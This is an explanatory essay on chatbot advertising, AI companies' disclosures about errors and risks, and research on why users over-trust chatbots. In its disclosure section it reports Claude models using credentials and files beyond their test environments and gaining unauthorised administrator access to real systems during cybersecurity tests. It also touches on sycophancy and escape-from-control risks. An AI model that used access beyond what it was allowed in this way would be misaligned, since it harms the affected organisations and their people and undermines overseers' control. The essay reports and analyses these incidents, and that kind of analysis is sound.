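The first probability is easy to estimate by asking the question many times, but the second is harder. The better comparison is between free accounts with ads on and free accounts that have opted out, provided that both get the same model. Paid accounts are a poor comparison because they often run on different models. If the advertised brand turns up more often in the accounts with ads on, advertising is probably influencing the answer while the chatbot writes it.

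That comparison would miss any influence that came through training, since both groups would be using the same biased model. To detect it, a tester could track brands before and after they start advertising. Suppose, with invented figures, that ChatGPT recommends a brand in 20% of answers before its first campaign and 26% afterwards, while similar brands that don't advertise go from 20% to 22%. Advertising would then seem to account for 4 of the 6 points. The tester would need about 3,400 answers in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. Even then, a company that launches a campaign in ChatGPT usually advertises elsewhere too, so the chatbot could be recommending the brand more often because it finds more web pages about its products.

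Besides counting brand names, a test should record how long each description is, whether it gives the price, and whether the chatbot raises more doubts about brands that don't advertise. When a sponsored product appears outside the marked ad space, the test should check whether the user is told who paid.

Outsiders can do some of this testing, and researchers have started to study ChatGPT's ads. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines who sees the ads, which is a separate question from whether they change the chatbot's answers. To test whether they do, researchers would benefit from a list of which companies advertised when, and from access to system prompts and the measurements OpenAI uses to decide which model to launch.

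Gradual steering would be the hardest to detect, because each answer could look fine on its own. A tester would have to randomly assign people to a chatbot with or without ads, follow them for months, and compare what they come to want and buy. OpenAI could run that experiment with its existing free users, but an outside researcher would need the company's cooperation.

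## What do companies tell users about errors and risks?

Outsiders can test only part of what a chatbot does, so people depend on what its developer discloses. AI companies disclose a great deal, but in different documents for different readers, and users get the least precise version.

### One weakness, four audiences

Claude makes mistakes, and when it works as an agent it sometimes does things nobody asked it to do. Anthropic has described these problems in very different terms to users, researchers, investors and the public.

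Claude users see a line under the chat box: "Claude is AI and can make mistakes. Please double-check responses." The same line appears under every answer, so it gives a user with high blood pressure no reason to check advice about ibuprofen more carefully than advice about French grammar. Anthropic's consumer terms are more helpful. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, quotes their warning that answers may be wrong "even if they appear accurate because of their level of detail". Anthropic also warns in the terms that the actions Claude takes for a user may not "operate as you intended".

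Developers give researchers figures, mostly in system cards, which they publish with a model to report tests, risks and safeguards. In November 2026, Help Net Security summarised tests in which Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside its test environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. Anthropic had deliberately weakened the environment, so customers should not expect the same rate.

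Companies tell investors about specific incidents. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) highlights the disclosure that four Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One of them used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic told investors it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

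Companies mostly give the public comparisons in their launch posts. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it called the model "the most robustly aligned model we have released to date".

| Audience | Document | What Anthropic discloses | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users | Line under the chat box | Claude "can make mistakes" | No rate, no kind of task |
| Users | Consumer terms | Detailed answers can still be wrong, and actions can go astray | Describes the fault but gives no rate |
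| Researchers | Published tests | Went outside the test environment in 3.1% of scenarios | Rate, conditions, earlier models |
| Investors | S-1 | Four models entered real systems | Specific events, no rate |
| Public | Launch post | Better aligned than earlier models | Ranking only |

Anthropic's S-1 is public, but it's a poor place to look for everyday errors. Its risk factors fill 93 of its 335 main pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). Mowshowitz considers filings of this kind mostly repetitious boilerplate. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) found that the S-1 mentions overreliance once, in passing, and never mentions deskilling, the loss of skills that people stop practising. He adds that it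 presents harms as possible costs to Anthropic. That is the purpose of a prospectus, but it means a wrong answer about ibuprofen counts as a risk there only if it leads to a lawsuit or a cancelled subscription.

### Error rates that don't reach the chat box

OpenAI has come closer than most companies to publishing what a user would want to know. For GPT-5's system card in August 2025, it tested models on prompts representative of real ChatGPT traffic, with web search switched on, and measured how many answers contained at least one major factual error. The fast version of GPT-5 made such an error in 11.6% of answers, compared with 20.6% for GPT-4o, the model it replaced. The reasoning version did so in 4.8%, compared with 22% for its predecessor, o3. These figures are rough because another AI model did the grading, and human checkers agreed with it on only 75% of the claims they reviewed.

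The line in ChatGPT, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info", gives no hint of any of this. By OpenAI's own measurements, an answer from the fast version was more than twice as likely to contain a major error. Yet when OpenAI stopped switching free users to reasoning automatically that December, it didn't tell them what the change would do to their error rate. (The gap may have been smaller for their new default, GPT-5.2 Instant.)

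Aaronson and Moreno (2026), in *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?*, compared the websites, terms and technical documents of OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. They found that none of the four websites named anyone accountable for responsible AI, and concluded that the technical documents explained little about how the companies protect individual users. That conclusion seems a bit harsh on OpenAI, whose system card, by their own summary, covers hallucinations, sycophancy, emotional dependency and performance on health questions. xAI's document concentrates on large-scale harm, and DeepSeek's doesn't discuss users' rights.

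Aaronson and Moreno also asked the chatbots five questions about user safety, but acknowledged that chatbots aren't designed to give verified information about their own systems. A user who asks ChatGPT how often it is wrong about medicines therefore gets another generated answer, which may also be wrong.

### What users agree to

Terms of service serve three separate purposes. An accuracy disclaimer warns that answers may be wrong. Under a warranty exclusion, the company promises nothing about quality, usually by providing the service "as is". A liability cap limits what the company will pay if something goes wrong.

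OpenAI tells users in its terms not to treat answers as a sole source of truth or a substitute for professional advice, and to evaluate them before relying on them. Google tells people not to rely on its services for medical, legal or financial advice. According to ConductAtlas's summary, Anthropic's terms make users solely responsible for verifying Claude's answers.

OpenAI's US terms have for years capped its total liability at $100 or the amount the customer paid in the previous twelve months, whichever is greater. Anthropic's cap works the same way but counts only six months of payments. Someone who pays $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic, and a free user could recover at most $100 from either. The caps apply only as far as the law allows.

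The companies' marketing doesn't always fit well with these terms. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-5 called it "our best model yet for health-related questions". The post also said that ChatGPT doesn't replace a medical professional, but OpenAI was still inviting people to ask health questions while its terms made them responsible for checking the answers.

### Why companies disclose

A company that sells shares to the public has to disclose its risks to investors. American securities law lets investors sue if the registration statement misstates or leaves out something important. Investors have a much harder time suing over a risk the company has described, so its lawyers have a strong incentive to list too many. No comparable rule requires the company to tell users its error rate.

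Reputation is another motive for disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* notes that companies have an incentive to publish test results because good scores help sell the product. Openness about risks can also attract customers. Ortutay describes Anthropic as courting businesses by emphasising how seriously it takes safety.

Warning users about errors can also protect the company from their complaints. If a user is harmed by following bad advice about ibuprofen, the company can point out that it told them to check. A vague warning works at least as well as a precise one here because it covers every possible mistake, so the company has little reason to replace "can make mistakes" with an error rate.

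### Why companies withhold

Chakravorti notes that Anthropic warned investors in its S-1 that opponents in court could use its public comments on AI's dangers against it. If a company publishes a 5% error rate for questions about medicines, a lawyer for an injured user can argue that the company knew people would be hurt. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that Anthropic also warned investors of large legal claims over agents that cause harm while acting for users. Anthropic described the protection its contracts offer as uncertain, but it does not disclose that doubt in its terms for users.

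Competition most affects what companies disclose about how they build their models. A company that regards its chips and training methods as an advantage won't describe them in detail, and one facing copyright suits has a reason not to list its training data.

The risk of losing sales is probably the main obstacle to publishing error rates, although economic theory suggests that competition could overcome it. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why sellers might reveal their quality without a law requiring it. Suppose five companies each sell a chatbot, with error rates of 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%, and no company publishes its rate. Users assume the average, 6%, for all of them. The companies with the two lowest rates would look better if they published, so they do. Users now assume 8% for the remaining three, which gives the company with the 6% rate a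 reason to publish. The company with the 8% rate then publishes for the same reason, and users can infer that the last chatbot has an error rate of 10%.

Competition pushes companies to disclose their error rates only if users can believe and compare the figures and treat silence as a bad sign. Chatbot companies have no shared test of everyday accuracy, and each would choose questions on which it does well. People also tend to judge silence too generously. In a 2021 laboratory experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin, players who received no information overestimated the hidden quality. So the first company to put "wrong in 2% of medical answers" under its chat box might lose customers to a rival that is wrong five times as often but publishes no figure.

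### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic record of what AI companies disclose, and the third edition of a study that began in 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model like those behind chatbots. The researchers asked 100 yes-or-no questions about each company's main model, covering what went into it, the model itself, and its use after release. Two people scored every answer independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then contest their scores, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

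The 13 companies scored an average of 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. The table shows five companies with consumer chatbots, and IBM for comparison. The last two columns show the share of questions each company answered adequately on two of the topics.

| Company | 2024 score | 2025 score | Risks | Monitoring after release |
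| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | 60% | 57% |
| Google | 47 | 41 | 20% | 43% |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | 60% | 71% |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | 20% | 29% |
| xAI | – | 14 | 0% | 0% |
| IBM | 64 | 95 | 100% | 100% |

The mean score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Much of that fall may come from a harder test. For 2025, the researchers wrote 55 new questions, kept only 9 unchanged and made many of the others stricter. Four of the 13 companies were also new to the index.

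Companies also cooperated less, which is better evidence of a decline. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. Anthropic was among those that didn't, so the researchers compiled its report from public information. Some companies also stopped disclosing some information. In 2024, for instance, AI21 Labs published how much computing and energy it used to train its model, but it did not in 2025.

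Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four had tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. The capability scores are also hard to rely on, because only two companies released the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests, and none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. Training on the test questions inflates a model's score.

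Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that the scores mainly reflect how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, since industry-wide incentives can't explain such wide differences. IBM shows that a company can publish nearly everything on the list and stay in business. But IBM and the other companies in the top three sell mainly to businesses, which can ask for this information before they sign a contract. A consumer company might well gain less from publishing it.

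Users also couldn't tell from a high score how far to trust an answer. Several of the 100 questions are relevant to them, such as whether the company publishes its system prompt, keeps a log of changes, or discloses that it serves a compressed version of the model, but none covers how often the finished service gives wrong answers.

### What the frontier laws require

Four laws now require, or will soon require, the largest developers to disclose more. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) gives the dates and duties for New York, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois audit rule.

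| Law | In force | What companies must publish | Other duties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | A safety framework | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | A safety framework | Independent audits every year from 2028 |
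| EU AI Act | August 2025 for general-purpose models | A summary of the training content | Give regulators technical documents on request; report serious incidents involving the most powerful models |

The American laws are mainly about severe risks. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. If a chatbot answered a million people's questions about ibuprofen and got 1% wrong, it would mislead 10,000 people, but the definition wouldn't cover these errors because they would be separate incidents of a kind that isn't listed. The report that accompanies a new model must state the model's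 intended uses and any general restrictions on use, but it needn't include an error rate.

California also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This rule makes the published frameworks more trustworthy, though it may also be why OpenAI promised so little in its Frontier Governance Framework.

Anthropic's documents have much the same focus as the laws. Its *Voluntary Commitments* lists the risks its compliance framework assesses: cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. Only the last is close to what an ordinary user might encounter. The first threat in Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in February 2026, is sabotage. Heidy Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. She argues that Anthropic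 has always paid too much attention to possible catastrophes and too little to ordinary chatbot errors, according to the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. A defender could answer that a catastrophe would be far worse and that customers already complain about ordinary errors, though this is less convincing for errors customers can't see.

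The EU's AI Act requires providers to state a system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but only for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A general-purpose chatbot doesn't normally count as high-risk, even when someone asks it about medicines.

### Assessors inside the companies

Outside evaluators might find what companies don't disclose. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six people from METR access similar to employees'. In *An update on independent evaluators*, the company explains that it can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

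In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope it has agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently. But according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company can redact confidential information and ask to delay a report.

The power to ask for a delay may matter more than it seems, because OpenAI has been replacing its best model every few months. A report held back for a couple of months could describe a model that most customers no longer use. Redactions are easier to defend, since the assessors may see customers' data and trade secrets, but readers can't tell whether a missing passage contained a trade secret or something embarrassing.

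These organisations mostly study how models work internally and whether they can act autonomously, deceive people or escape oversight. Nothing announced so far commits them to measuring how often free users get wrong advice about headaches, though their access might let them do so.

### What a user would need to know

A man with high blood pressure would benefit most from an error rate for questions about medicines, measured on the plan he uses at its default settings. No major consumer service regularly publishes one. OpenAI's GPT-5 figures came from realistic traffic, but they combined all kinds of questions and covered a single launch. Its health tests score a model against criteria written by doctors and don't count dangerous answers in everyday use.

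He would also want to know how often the service is wrong without warning him. In the example of the two invented services, B was less accurate than A but safer, because it made fewer errors without warning. No company publishes this error rate for its chatbot.

Companies are better at telling users about changes. All 13 companies in the index had a change log, Anthropic publishes Claude's main system prompts, and its post-mortems have been unusually frank. But users have to look for release notes, and companies rarely explain in them whether a change makes answers more or less accurate.

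Cost is not a good reason to withhold the error rates. If about 5% of answers are wrong, a company needs to check roughly 1,800 answers to estimate the rate to within one percentage point. Assuming a pharmacist or other expert charges $5 to check each answer, this would cost about $9,000. Checking twenty kinds of question on two price plans every month would cost about $4.4 million a year, less than 0.01% of OpenAI's annual sales. The company would first have to remove personal details from the conversations, as OpenAI did when it tested GPT-5.

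## Why do people trust chatbots more than their accuracy warrants?

A user who can't find a chatbot's error rate has to judge an answer by reading it. Most people do this badly because they notice features such as tone, length and detail, which are poor signs of accuracy.

### What readers can't see

A language model assigns a probability to each answer it might give. These probabilities are fairly informative about whether an answer is right, but users don't normally see them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of that information users get from a model's written answers. They showed 122 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answer and its usual explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

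People generally overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 60% of the time, compared with 75% to 78% for the models' internal probabilities and 50% for guessing.

The researchers deliberately included many questions the models were unsure of, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. People used to easier questions could reasonably have expected better, which may explain some of the overestimate, but not why they could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones.

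### Confident wording

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested how a chatbot's phrasing affects whether people rely on its answer. Nobody relied on answers introduced with "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's", compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". The paper's percentages are mostly multiples of four, so each phrase probably had only about 25 ratings, but people clearly relied more on answers that sounded more certain.

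Relying on confident wording makes sense only if confident answers are usually right. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) asked models to add a phrase expressing certainty or doubt to their answers. When GPT-4o used its strongest phrases, it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 15% in Japanese. The researchers then showed bilingual people, 45 for each language pair, the opening words of answers to difficult geography questions and asked them to either rely on the chatbot or look the answer up. When the phrase was strong, participants relied on the chatbot 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese.

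If we multiply the error rate by the reliance rate, people would believe a wrong answer in about 7.5% of confidently worded cases in English and 11.7% in Japanese. These figures are rough because the error rates come from exam questions and the reliance rates from geography trivia. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese, as Japanese speakers do, but people also took the hedges less seriously.

Chatbots rarely say how sure they are unless someone asks. Rathi and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied on plain statements even more than on emphatic ones. So if a chatbot tells a man with high blood pressure that "ibuprofen is fine," he may treat the answer as certain even without a word like "certainly."

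### Longer explanations

In a second experiment with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of GPT-3.5's explanations, with a median of 115 words for long ones and 34 for short ones. People trusted answers with long explanations more, but the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% on that measure with long explanations and 57% when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure".

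Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 Americans difficult factual questions with answers from an invented chatbot called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
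| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(People agreed with wrong answers so often because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Trusting a detailed explanation is reasonable with human advisers, since someone who can explain at length why a drug is safe has usually studied it. But a language model can explain a wrong answer as easily as a right one. The researchers produced Theta's explanations for wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why the incorrect answer was correct.

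Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. Some readers evidently noticed the contradictions, but most people still agreed with the answers.

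### A human-like manner

Chatbots say "I", ask follow-up questions and express sympathy. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025), a review of the research, argues that this human-like language leads people to think a chatbot is more competent than it is.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of conversation more directly. People answered 30 questions about physics, probability and similar subjects, then discussed five of them with an adviser who argued for an answer the researchers had chosen. Talking to a chatbot changed people's answers much more often than reading a single line stating the chatbot's answer.

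In another of their experiments, however, people trusted chatbot advisers 83% of the time and human advisers only 65%, which suggests that seeming human isn't the main source of trust. The human advisers were other participants, not experts, and a chatbot can produce a fluent argument for almost anything within seconds. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with changing people's minds, but the researchers didn't assign it at random, so they can't show that it was the cause.

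### Trust carried over from easy questions

MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* describes how people guess what others know. If a friend is fussy about grammar, you might expect that friend to write good sentences too. Such guesses work fairly well when they are about people, because human skills tend to go together. Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan collected nearly 19,000 examples of these guesses across 79 tasks and found that people were much worse at predicting what a language model would get right than what a person would. Someone whose chatbot has corrected his French perfectly for a year has learned very little about how well it knows drug interactions.

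The first experiment by Jones and colleagues shows how much a chatbot's record can affect whether people follow it. Each of 123 students had four conversations about questions they felt confident about, then a fifth about the one they felt least sure of. In the first four, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, and students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth, they followed a chatbot with a perfect record 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Even when a previously reliable chatbot argued for a false answer, it persuaded students significantly more often than chance, although only 24 were in this situation.

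When the researchers repeated the experiment without revealing the correct answers, people no longer adjusted how much they relied on each chatbot. They followed the one that had always been wrong in 48% of cases and the one that had always been right in 38%. Reliance tended to start high and fall only when people saw evidence of mistakes. A man whose headache goes away after he follows a chatbot's advice doesn't see whether that advice harmed his kidneys.

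### The feeling of understanding

People also overestimate how well they understand things they use. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate their understanding of devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets. After writing step-by-step accounts of how some of the devices work, participants rated their understanding lower. This happened first with 16 Yale graduate students and then with larger groups. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. The illusion was much weaker for facts, such as the names of capital cities, and for procedures, such as baking biscuits, where people can more easily tell what they don't know.

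Rozenblit and Keil wrote long before ChatGPT, so applying their idea to chatbots is an inference. But a chatbot is about as easy to use as a flush toilet and far harder to explain. A daily user may feel he knows roughly how it works and believe that it looks things up. If he tried to write down what happens after he presses enter, he would probably find he doesn't know whether the chatbot consulted a source, such as a drug leaflet, or wrote the answer without one.

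The illusion may also extend to the topic being discussed. After reading a clear paragraph about ibuprofen and the kidneys, the man may feel he understands the risk and has nothing left to ask. Explaining the answer in his own words would expose gaps in his understanding, but it wouldn't necessarily reveal whether the answer was wrong.

### When people don't check

Checking a chatbot's answers takes time, so it isn't always worth doing. Suppose a man asks a chatbot 40 questions about his taxes and insurance. He believes 90% of its answers are right, but only 75% are, so he expects 4 errors and gets 10. Each error costs him $50, and checking an answer takes $8 worth of his time.

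Checking a chatbot's answer is worth the chance of an error multiplied by the error's cost. Suppose a check costs a user $8 and an error would cost him $50. He thinks the chatbot is wrong 10% of the time, so he values a check at 0.10 × $50 = $5 and doesn't make one. The true error rate is 25%, which makes a check worth 0.25 × $50 = $12.50, so he should check. The break-even point is an error rate of 16%.

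| What he checks | Cost of checking | Errors missed | Cost of missed errors | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | $0 | 10 | $500 | $500 |
| Everything | $320 | 0 | $0 | $320 |
| Only ten answers marked "unsure", which include seven of the errors | $80 | 3 | $150 | $230 |

Over-trusting the chatbot costs him $180. Even with no improvement in its accuracy, he would save that $180 if he knew its true error rate, and another $90 if he knew which answers were doubtful.

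Experience may not correct his belief. If he notices 30% of the errors, he sees three. He expected four, so he concludes that the chatbot is slightly better than he thought.

The example assumes that a check always finds the error. If it finds only 60% of errors, each check is worth $7.50, which is less than it costs. Checks in the experiment with Theta were much less effective than that. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When people did click, they spent 2.1 minutes on the question instead of 1.1. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. Some of that gap may exist because careful people click more.

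People also skip checks that take almost no effort. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. Some participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to give either correct answers or confident wrong ones. People accepted the wrong answers 80% of the time, according to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’*. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender* reports that participants' accuracy fell to about 31% with faulty advice, and that people who enjoy thinking hard resisted it better.

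A chatbot can also stop people from admitting that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments in which they asked 3,132 people about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details their chatbot almost always got wrong. In one experiment, people declined to answer 44% of the questions when they had no chatbot and 3% when they could consult one.

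In another experiment, people won 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering made sense only if they were more than 50% sure. Access to the chatbot raised their average confidence from 38 to 74 and lowered the share of correct answers from 33% to 17%. If we read those confidence ratings as percentages, people with the chatbot expected, on average, to gain by answering. The money made people consult the chatbot slightly less, but it didn't restore their willingness to say "I don't know".

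Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions where following the chatbot was a mistake, and they acknowledge that following AI advice is usually rational. Their results show how people react to a bad answer, but not how often everyday users get one.

### Using chatbots without trusting them

People report more scepticism in surveys than they show in these experiments. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for a 2025 report. About two-thirds said they used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. In that year's survey by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to, but 46% distrusted the tools' accuracy and 33% trusted it. Both surveys predate today's models.

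Using a tool you distrust can be sensible. A programmer can run the code a chatbot writes and see whether it works, so a tool that is often wrong may still save time. Relying on such a tool is riskier when people don't check its output. In the Melbourne survey, about two-thirds of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it.

People who tell pollsters that chatbots make things up may still believe a wrong answer that looks well informed. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people rely on a system for reasons other than trust, such as saving time or effort, so surveys about trust are a poor guide to what people do with an answer.

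### Which remedies work?

The standard warning under the chat box can't tell the man with 40 questions which ten answers to check.

A chatbot can instead express doubt about particular answers. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), an earlier experiment led by Sunnie Kim, who also led the Theta study, gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. A chatbot answered half of them correctly. Two versions of it also hedged on half of their answers, one in the first person and the other impersonally. The table shows how often people's final answers were correct.

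| What people saw | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | All questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No chatbot | 77.9% | 64.7% | 74.2% |
| Chatbot that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% | 63.9% |
| Chatbot that sometimes said "I'm not sure, but…" | 90.2% | 47.8% | 72.8% |
| Chatbot that sometimes said "There is uncertainty, but…" | 88.7% | 40.1% | 67.9% |

First-person hedging clearly helped, and the impersonal version had a smaller effect that could be due to chance. The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedge didn't indicate whether the answer was wrong. The hedges probably worked by making people more careful, but they also led people to reject some correct answers. When the chatbot was right, people in the impersonal group answered correctly 95% of the time without a hedge and 83% of the time with one.

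Hedges should work better if they appear on the doubtful answers. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. Readers' confidence then tracked accuracy much more closely, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, because most of them didn't know enough to find a better one. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps most when readers can check another source.

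Giving people more detail about a chatbot's uncertainty can make them rely on it more. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, showed 192 people answers to medical questions with either no uncertainty information, one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or doubtful words highlighted in red. Highlighting words made people agree with the chatbot more, perhaps because the unhighlighted words looked verified. Scores for each step made people less likely to search the web or open links. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

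Sources had a better result in the study of Theta, where they reduced agreement with wrong answers and increased agreement with right ones. But chatbots nearly always explain their answers, and adding sources to an explanation lowered agreement with wrong answers only from 83% to 77%. The study's sources were also mostly accurate and relevant, which people can't count on in everyday use.

Another approach is to make people think before they see the advice. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested designs that made people answer first, wait for the AI's suggestion, or ask to see it. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to those that reduced it most.

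Microsoft suggests hedged wording to product designers as one way to reduce overreliance, but warns that such measures can backfire and need testing with actual users.

### Trusting too little

Trusting a chatbot too little is expensive too. Suppose the chatbot that answers the 40 questions is right 95% of the time, but the user believes it is right only 60% of the time and checks every answer. He spends $320 to avoid two errors that would have cost a total of $100, so he loses $220, more than over-trust cost in the earlier example. Too little trust can also harm his health, for example if the chatbot correctly says that ibuprofen may be unsafe with his tablets and he takes it anyway because "chatbots make things up".

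Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for a reluctance to use good automated advice. In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched a forecasting algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster.

Experts can also trust chatbots too little. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through written cases, some with GPT-4 and some with only their usual resources. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. At least on these cases, the doctors with GPT-4 would have done better if they had followed it more often. Real patients are harder because nobody gives the model a summary with all the relevant facts, but models have also improved a great deal since the trial.

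The results of *I'm Not Sure, But…* suggest how accurate a chatbot must be to help people who over-rely on it. Compared with having no chatbot, using one that never hedged raised people's accuracy by 10.6 points when it was right and lowered it by 31.7 points when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, the chatbot would help overall once it was right more than 75% of the time. With first-person hedges, the threshold would be about 58%. The chatbot in the study was right only 50% of the time, so people without one did best.

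Current models are well above 75% accurate on many everyday questions, so telling everybody to trust chatbots less would be bad advice. People need to trust them less on some questions and more on others. Ibrahim and colleagues add that as models improve, the remaining errors become harder to detect because the answers are more convincing.

### What companies gain from over-trust

Confident, detailed answers please users. In the study of Theta, adding an explanation to a correct answer raised people's average rating of its justification from 2.6 to 5.5 out of 7. The share who said they were likely to ask a follow-up question fell from 71% to 28%. On a free or flat-price plan, every follow-up costs the company money. People who don't check answers also notice fewer errors, so they have fewer reasons to complain or cancel.

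By contrast, a company can lose users when its chatbot admits uncertainty. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, first-person hedging lowered people's willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. With impersonal hedging, willingness was 3.36, but this wording prevented only about half as many mistakes as the first-person version. A company that judged an A/B test mainly by return visits would probably choose impersonal hedges or none.

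A company loses this trust when users discover errors, as the students in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues did. Algorithm aversion suggests that such people may also stop using the chatbot for tasks it does well. Over-trust is therefore most profitable where users rarely discover mistakes, as with much medical advice.

None of this proves that companies set out to make people over-trust their products, though the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) argues in *AI Chatbots and Trust* that they do. He calls sycophancy a design decision and blames "corporate for-profit decisions" for chatbots' overconfidence and their use of "I". His explanation of overconfidence is too simple, because a model can learn to sound sure from raters' preferences without anybody asking for it. Human-like features can also have more than one purpose. Showing an answer word by word makes the chatbot seem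 to be typing, but it also lets people start reading sooner. First-person wording also made the hedges work better.

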